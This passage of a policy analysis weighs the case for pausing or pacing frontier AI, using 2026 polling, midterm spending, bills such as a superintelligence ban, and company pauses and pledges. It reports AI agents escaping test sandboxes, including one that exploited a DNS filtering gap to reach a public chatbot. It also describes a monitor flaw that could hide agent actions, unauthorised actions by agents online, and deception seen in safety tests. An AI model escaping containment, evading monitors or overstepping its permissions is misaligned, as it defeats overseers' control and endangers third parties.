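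The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to doing its own research. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended work, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic does not contradict this, because AI can greatly speed up researchers before it can replace them. But in the meantime, that acceleration can push capabilities further ahead of institutions, which makes the extra time a slowdown would provide more valuable.

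### Which objections also apply to pacing

| Objection | A pause itself | Campaigning for a pause | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development would restart in worse conditions | Applies | Applies if the campaign wins | Hardly applies |
| The law that passes will be unilateral and badly aimed | Does not apply to an international pause | Applies | Partly applies |
| The demand discredits milder rules | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
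| Public pressure makes companies work on appearances | Does not apply | Applies | Applies to voluntary pacing |
| Companies can slow down without government help | Applies | Applies | Applies to coordinated pacing |
| Institutions set the pace of AI's effects | Partly applies | Applies | Partly applies |

Pacing mostly escapes Leicht's fear of a restart because companies would keep their staff, customers and investors, probably even under a strict compute cap.

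Pacing is more exposed to the problem of a half-finished law. Amodei's plan also starts in the United States and leaves the authoritarian states until last, and Congress could easily pass the reporting rules without the limit on the speed of development. The damage would be smaller, though, because a wait of two or three months uses up much less of the American lead than an open-ended halt does.

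The administration's argument was aimed at pacing from the start. Sacks has no complaint about a company that slows down by itself, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is what he asked for. But he objects when companies want the government to coordinate the slowdown, and nearly every version that would bind their rivals requires that coordination.

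## Whether public pressure has moved governments

In PauseAI's account, public worry changes how people vote, politicians respond by passing laws, and enough national laws lead to a treaty. Until the autumn of 2026, campaigners had only anecdotes to support most of those steps. In the US midterm elections on 3 November, candidates argued about AI and interest groups spent heavily on it. Members of Congress have also proposed several laws on frontier AI, including one that would halt it.

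### What people say about the speed of AI

The best-documented poll of the year is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Between 24 and 28 September, interviewers asked 2,140 American adults, from a panel recruited by random sampling, about the pace of AI development in the country. Of these, 64% thought it was too fast, 8% too slow, and roughly a quarter about right, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also said "too fast".

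Other pollsters got quite different numbers. In May, 71% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In September, another poll put the figure at only half of voters (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Differences in wording and in who was asked could explain much of that gap. An Ipsos poll from March, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), found that 66% agreed AI development needed to slow down. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so asking the question that way usually inflates support.

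None of these questions mentioned a pause, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. This seems to be the most common view. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's.

A ban on superintelligence alone has more support. In a survey published days before the midterms, over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Campaigners' polls need more careful interpretation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". A person could agree with that and conclude only that companies should add safeguards.

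The administration's main argument against slowing down is competition with China, which does not seem to persuade most people. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But neither question measured whether people would still choose caution if it meant that China developed advanced AI first, which is the choice a politician voting for a pause would have to defend.

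### Whether it changes votes

Politicians care less about how many people hold a view than about how many will base their vote on it, which political scientists call salience. In 2023, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. That measure is crude, since Medicare and Social Security were named no more often, and politicians certainly fear voters who care about those programs.

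By November 2026, AI was affecting elections mainly through data centres. A majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed building them in their own communities. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry. In Edgewater, Florida, they added a ban to the city's charter. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

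Opposition to data centres also featured in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have many data centres.

Much of this has little to do with losing control of AI. A person who votes against a nearby data centre may be thinking about electricity bills, water or noise. The polls show widespread worry about human control, and the elections show that many people will vote against data centres, but this doesn't show that the worry caused the votes.

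Analysts also disagree about how much AI mattered to the national result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victory to anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centres helped. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, take a middle view, arguing that AI probably contributed to concerns that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. If so, an exit poll can't easily separate AI from those other complaints. Voters can also call an issue important without it changing their vote.

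### What the money bought

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $72.3 million in the 2026 cycle, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that want lighter ones spent $27.9 million. Anthropic and some of its staff helped fund the stricter side, so "industry against safety" is a misleading label for this contest.

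The main group on the other side, Leading the Future, gets money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It lost all three competitive general-election races it had picked. Its largest bet of the three was on the Senate race in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), where the winner had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

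The Public First network's results are more informative because this Anthropic-funded group backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. If voters had rewarded candidates for their views on AI safety, both groups should have done well. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Party appears to have mattered far more than AI policy.

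Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, want to make AI money a political liability. Between them they opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost. But nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. The wave does not explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who is a Democrat, but a single race is limited evidence.

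Politicians may draw a simpler lesson than the evidence supports. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing their tactics even before polling day in response to a backlash from both parties. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less from now on. Representative Lori Trahan, who has a bill of her own, already argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. If enough of her colleagues believe that voters backed guardrails, they may legislate whether or not it is true.

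### The bill that would stop development

On 23 September 2026, six weeks before the election, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. It goes much further than Sanders's earlier moratorium on data centres.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes undermining the US government. The first threshold is surprisingly low, since most definitions require AI that far exceeds people. A lawyer could argue that some existing models already meet it.

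The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in safety tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but how many it covered would depend largely on how regulators interpreted the list of characteristics.

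The pause on advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set clear rules and review procedures. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it. The department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that did so would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

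This makes the length of the pause depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a like-minded secretary, approve weak rules quickly and end it within months, while one who favoured it could take years over the rules. The sponsors' summary includes no requirement that anyone solve the problem of controlling AI before the pause ends, although the separate ban on superintelligence would remain.

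The bill would also make it US policy to seek an international ban through diplomacy and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause before other countries agree to one, which is the order of events Leicht fears.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, did not. Its head praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

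### Milder proposals and their chances

Three other proposals have a better chance. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much more power they would give the government.

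| Proposal | Main powers | Could it stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new department has rules | Yes, immediately |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties | It could slow it, but most measures would take 18 months to start |
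| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | It could stop a release, but approval for release alone would not stop training |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan, revised) | Blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Only one model at a time |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's pacing, and it has one Republican backer. A release rule like the MONITOR Act's is weaker than it may look, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The company would still lose the income from selling that model, which might slow it somewhat.

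None of the four proposals was law in early December 2026. On 7 December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as something the midterms could bring. The current Congress ends in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory approval for the most powerful models would pass in the first few months of 2027. Democrats then looked likely to have up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a defeat, but that nothing about Trump is certain.

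The Democrats may not vote together either. Irwin and colleagues expect pressure to deliver on AI to split them, because very different kinds of Democrat won. Voters want action but have not settled on who should take it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

So far, public pressure has produced binding rules mostly at the local level. Goldman Sachs told investors after the election to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. These moratoria could restrict the supply of computing power more than any law now before Congress, even if no one decides to pause frontier AI. Companies could still keep training on the chips they already have.

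### The European campaign against modified crops

Campaigners have beaten a powerful industry before. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetically modified crops, and Europe had almost no rules on them until 1990. By the end of the 1990s, European governments had stopped approving new genetically modified crops.

The change began with events mostly unrelated to the crops. In March 1996, the mad cow crisis broke out in Britain just as the first modified crops were arriving in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Newspapers started to write about modified food as a threat. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Campaigners had been active since the 1980s and stepped up their protests as the news turned in their favour.

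The campaigners also had allies who could use the opportunity. Green parties held office in several countries, and farmers, consumer groups and religious groups joined the campaign. From 1997, individual governments banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999, which showed politicians what shoppers wanted. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more modified crops, and a de facto moratorium began. Small, theatrical protests got plenty of coverage, and the campaign does not seem to have needed a march of tens of thousands of people.

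The protesters also had a villain in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". It was one of the few companies that dominated the market for modified seed. Early AI protesters talked more about probabilities of extinction, and when they blamed anything, they often blamed the race itself. Anger at an identifiable wrongdoer usually brings more people onto the streets than a calculation of risk does. This may be one reason data centres have mobilised so many voters, since they have owners and neighbours can see who gains and who loses.

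AI campaigners have more of these advantages than they had in 2023, when hardly any politician supported a pause. They now have sponsors in Congress and interest from both ends of politics. Sanders and Steve Bannon attended the same AI conference in September (Janssen, 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). The Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation also gave campaigners trigger events about AI itself, an advantage the crop protesters lacked.

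Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops differs from a pause on frontier AI in important ways. European governments could each refuse the crops without a treaty, and few of them thought that falling behind would endanger their security. Shoppers gave up very little because the crops offered them no obvious benefit, whereas many people use AI every day. The moratorium also did not stop the technology elsewhere. By 2018, European farmers grew modified crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, and American farmers on more than 70 million. Europeans who didn't want to eat the crops could still count that as a success, but a similar result for AI would not reassure people afraid of superintelligence, because a system built in one country could threaten everybody.

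### Whether disruption helps the moderates

Crop protesters also blocked ships and destroyed fields. Partly as a result, the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Stop AI's blockades raise the related question of whether disruption helps or harms a more respectable group such as PauseAI.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement, then judged the moderate one. The researchers varied the other group's tactics and demands. The moderates won more support when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because they looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have the same effect. This supports Elmore's observation about radical vegans, although people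 may react differently to a protest that disrupts their own day than to one they only read about.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect in a real protest. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's ring road, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, and the annual UN climate summit was also under way that week, which could explain some of the increase.

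Violent protest is much riskier than nonviolent protest. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, and found that the Democratic vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. To isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, possibly enough to decide that year's presidential election.

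PauseAI therefore has good grounds for its rule against violence, but weaker grounds for keeping its distance from every illegal blockade. Nobody has run these tests on AI protests. Unlike the other causes, a pause has some of its most useful allies working at the companies that protesters blockade, and they may stop helping if they feel under attack.

### Which pressure did the work

Protests, incidents, warnings from employees and fears about jobs all increased during 2026, so any of them could explain what politicians did next. The order of events rules out some of the stronger causal claims.

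The movement did not create the majority for slowing down. In August 2023, when PauseAI was only a few months old, 72% of voters already preferred slower development, according to a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute reported by Public Citizen. Steady campaigning did not steadily increase concern either. Attitudes to AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, according to Gallup (2026), even though PauseAI was protesting throughout.

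Worry about jobs better explains the cooling, which was sharpest among young adults. They became more sceptical about AI's effect on employment, among other things. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. The poll came four months before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have started the trend. It may have made people who were already worried care more, but the polls on speed do not measure that.

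Warnings from insiders had the clearest effect on legislation. When Sanders presented his bill, he argued that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them continue. He announced the bill in the same month that Coxon resigned and Amodei called for pacing. The warnings may not have been his real reason, as he had been trying to restrict the industry since the spring. But his argument came from executives and employees, who could make it with more authority than any protester.

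Organised protest may have helped in ways that polls and bill texts don't record, for example by making nervous politicians feel less alone. PauseAI and ControlAI could test this fairly cheaply by listing the districts they hope to reach, choosing at random which half to approach first, and then comparing what the representatives in each half say and how they vote.

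## Whether companies have slowed down under pressure

A company's managers can slow down or stop a training run the day they decide to, without waiting for a law, so campaigners and worried employees also try to influence companies directly. Recruits, customers, investors and governments can influence them too, and accidents can force a company to act when nobody outside has asked it to. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and Anthropic slowed down twice, so we can compare these pressures.

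### Staff, recruits and customers

Employees have power because skilled AI researchers are scarce and see dangers that outsiders can't. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

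Staff worried about frontier AI seem to have had less success with their own managers. OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings. The July letter on pacing asked the US government for help, although many signatories could have made demands of their own employers.

Staff can also oppose a slowdown. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and had not asked for a pause, so employees were not rejecting a safety measure. But many of them hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and a long halt to development would also threaten such payouts.

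For pressure from recruits, the main evidence is Amodei's own account of the "race to the top", which concerns safety practices, not speed.

Customers can refuse to buy from a company they don't trust. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for auditing AI safety that more than 250 executives from large American companies helped to develop, so business customers evidently care about safety. But they want products that won't leak their data or break their systems, and a company can offer those while training its next model as fast as it can. Customers who leave will probably take their money to another frontier company, which doesn't slow the industry.

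### The dispute over Google DeepMind's promises

Protesters can embarrass a company most easily when it has made a promise they can accuse it of breaking. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and to be open about how they did it, including the role of governments and other outsiders. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April.

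PauseAI accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises and protested outside DeepMind's London office that June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. The signatories wanted Google to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, to say which outsiders had tested its models, and to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. The definition mattered because Google had labelled the March release experimental. Google said it had kept its commitments. According to Time magazine, Google gave the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release.

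The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing safety documents and let companies withhold sensitive information, so Google could argue that a three-week delay did not violate their wording. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the commitments' purpose, since people were already using the model when the documents came out.

Google published a safety report on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, the month it launched. The parliamentarians' letter may have contributed, but European Union rules for such models had also started to apply that August. In any case, they had asked for prompt reports, not slower development.

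### OpenAI stops twice

The Hugging Face breach, rather than protest, led OpenAI to pause some of its work. The company immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

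OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The breach probably came first in OpenAI's thinking, because the pause began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), and OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level.

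Some training and testing continued on a smaller scale. When OpenAI announced the pause, it had already restarted reinforcement learning, but its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. The company had isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and expanded its automated monitoring. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from the monitors was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

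These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

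OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this.

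The second pause coincided with larger changes to how OpenAI decides whether to train. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers' performance reviews would also take safety into account.

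By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. It could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

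### What the pauses can test

OpenAI's pauses are the best available test of the fear that a company will lose its place if it stops alone. OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it stayed near the front. On 18 November, Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their training in the previous four months.

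Anthropic's pause became public at the start of September. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic, like OpenAI, temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. It changed course after its own agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, so its pause is only weak evidence that one company's restraint encourages another's.

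*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement to follow such rules. Google's autumn releases suggest that any lull was short.

The pauses were also too brief to provide much evidence. The first lasted two weeks. OpenAI dates the second from 20 September to 1 October, but it stopped only one run at first, so the full halt was probably shorter. A rival six months behind cannot catch up in eleven days. Rivals also could not respond to the first pause while it lasted, because OpenAI announced it only afterwards.

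OpenAI also gave up little business. On 29 September, while training was still stopped, it presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference. But during a pause of several years, its existing models would fall behind and customers would start to leave.

OpenAI stopped to close security gaps and restarted when it believed it had closed them. PauseAI wants development to stop until researchers know how to control much stronger systems, which is a far harder condition to meet. Still, OpenAI's halt shows that a frontier company can stop its most important work at short notice and survive, which is useful to know if anyone negotiates a longer halt.

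### Pledges to stop

A company can also promise in advance to stop if its safeguards fall behind. Managers then make the decision before they have a finished model and a launch date, and outsiders can hold them to it. The British government recommended this in 2023 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Conditions for halting development later became a standard feature of company safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

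OpenAI's promise had some effect. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required extra safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already put Astra under its strictest security and kept work on hold until it could move that work to safer systems.

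OpenAI still decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The leaders can also rewrite the policy, and their 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see the framework updated.

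Anthropic went further in weakening its pledge. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of stronger models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one, to delay development only in circumstances such as when Anthropic leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. In the new version, Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

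Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. This is the usual argument for why no company stops first, but Anthropic had promised that it would. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it had far less revenue to lose.

Both of Anthropic's slowdowns in 2026 came after it had given up the stronger promise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation for the delay to Anthropic's next model, which was that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security. So a company may slow down without a pledge, but outsiders then can't know beforehand when it will, or object if it doesn't.

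### Governments and the White House accord

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Both interventions restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

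Laws have so far had more effect on what companies disclose than on whether they slow down. OpenAI has published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. California has also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing, and is asking a court to order safeguards. News of the suit came in November, after both pauses, so it cannot have caused them.

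President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

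- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, but it creates no legal duty and has no penalties. None of its four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Deutscher notes that the companies already had several of the measures in place, and that OpenAI's internal controls had not prevented the Hugging Face breach.

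The outside auditor and the board committee could still be useful. An auditor who finds a serious problem would report it to directors who don't run the training team, and the directors would find it harder to claim they hadn't known. But outsiders won't be able to tell whether the signatories are keeping their commitments unless the companies publish the audits.

OpenAI has since asked for more than the accord provides. In October, its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed pacing through joint action by companies and governments. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each time developers reached an agreed threshold, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing.

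Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Without those details, companies cannot know whether the proposal would ever require them to stop.

### Anthropic's shareholders and founders

Investors have been willing to pay for growth despite the danger, though they could demand caution because a catastrophe would destroy the value of their shares. According to Basu, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When Anthropic went public on 19 November, it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest offering on record, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated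 Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

Those shareholders have almost no say in how fast Anthropic develops AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On nearly everything else, one special share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

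This protects the company from an investor revolt if it chooses to slow down, but it also protects the founders from investors who think they are moving too fast. Anthropic still needs money to pay for computing power, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise capital and to keep staff who are paid partly in stock. Each founder's remaining fifth could also still be worth a fortune.

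Investors have had one early chance to punish a company for restraint. Eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei disclosed that its next model would be delayed. The shares had already dipped below the offer price in their first week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). Other news could easily explain the rise, and six weeks is a short time, but investors evidently did not abandon the stock.

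Basu reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which implies that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also want a return.

### What came before each change

| Change | What preceded it | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
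| Google let Project Maven lapse (2018) | Staff petition and resignations | Staff pressure |
| Anthropic withdrew two models (June 2026) | US export controls | Government order |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Laws in California and the EU | Government pressure |
| OpenAI's two pauses | Agents escaped from its test environments | Incidents |
| Anthropic's halt to some reinforcement learning | Its own agents' unauthorised actions | Incidents |
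| Google's prompter safety report (2025) | Parliamentarians' letter; new EU rules | Unclear |
| White House accord | Incidents; calls for pacing; White House opposition to regulation | Unclear |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Employee letter; Coxon's resignation; proposed laws | Unclear |

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of the unclear cases because the company says no incident prompted it. Staff, politicians and the public had been demanding more caution for months. But Amodei had also been arguing for pacing since September, and it would have looked odd if his company had not slowed down.

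Publicity may partly explain even the pauses that followed incidents. When OpenAI stopped training in late July, it was already under public scrutiny because it had admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped the affected run before the public knew that anything had happened, which suggests that it was responding to the accident itself. However, it announced the wider halt on 25 September, in the same week that Altman addressed the UN Security Council and outside researchers reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange.

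## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

Outsiders could confirm only part of what OpenAI did during its pauses, even though the company wanted to be believed. Under an international pause, inspectors would have to check on governments, some of which might be trying to deceive them.

There are good reasons to think a pause would be impossible to verify and enforce. Training an AI model is arithmetic, done on hardware that looks much like other computers from a distance, and it produces a file that anyone can copy. Every year, developers need fewer chips to train a model of the same ability, and they can divide a training run among many sites, so inspectors can't watch only the largest data centers.

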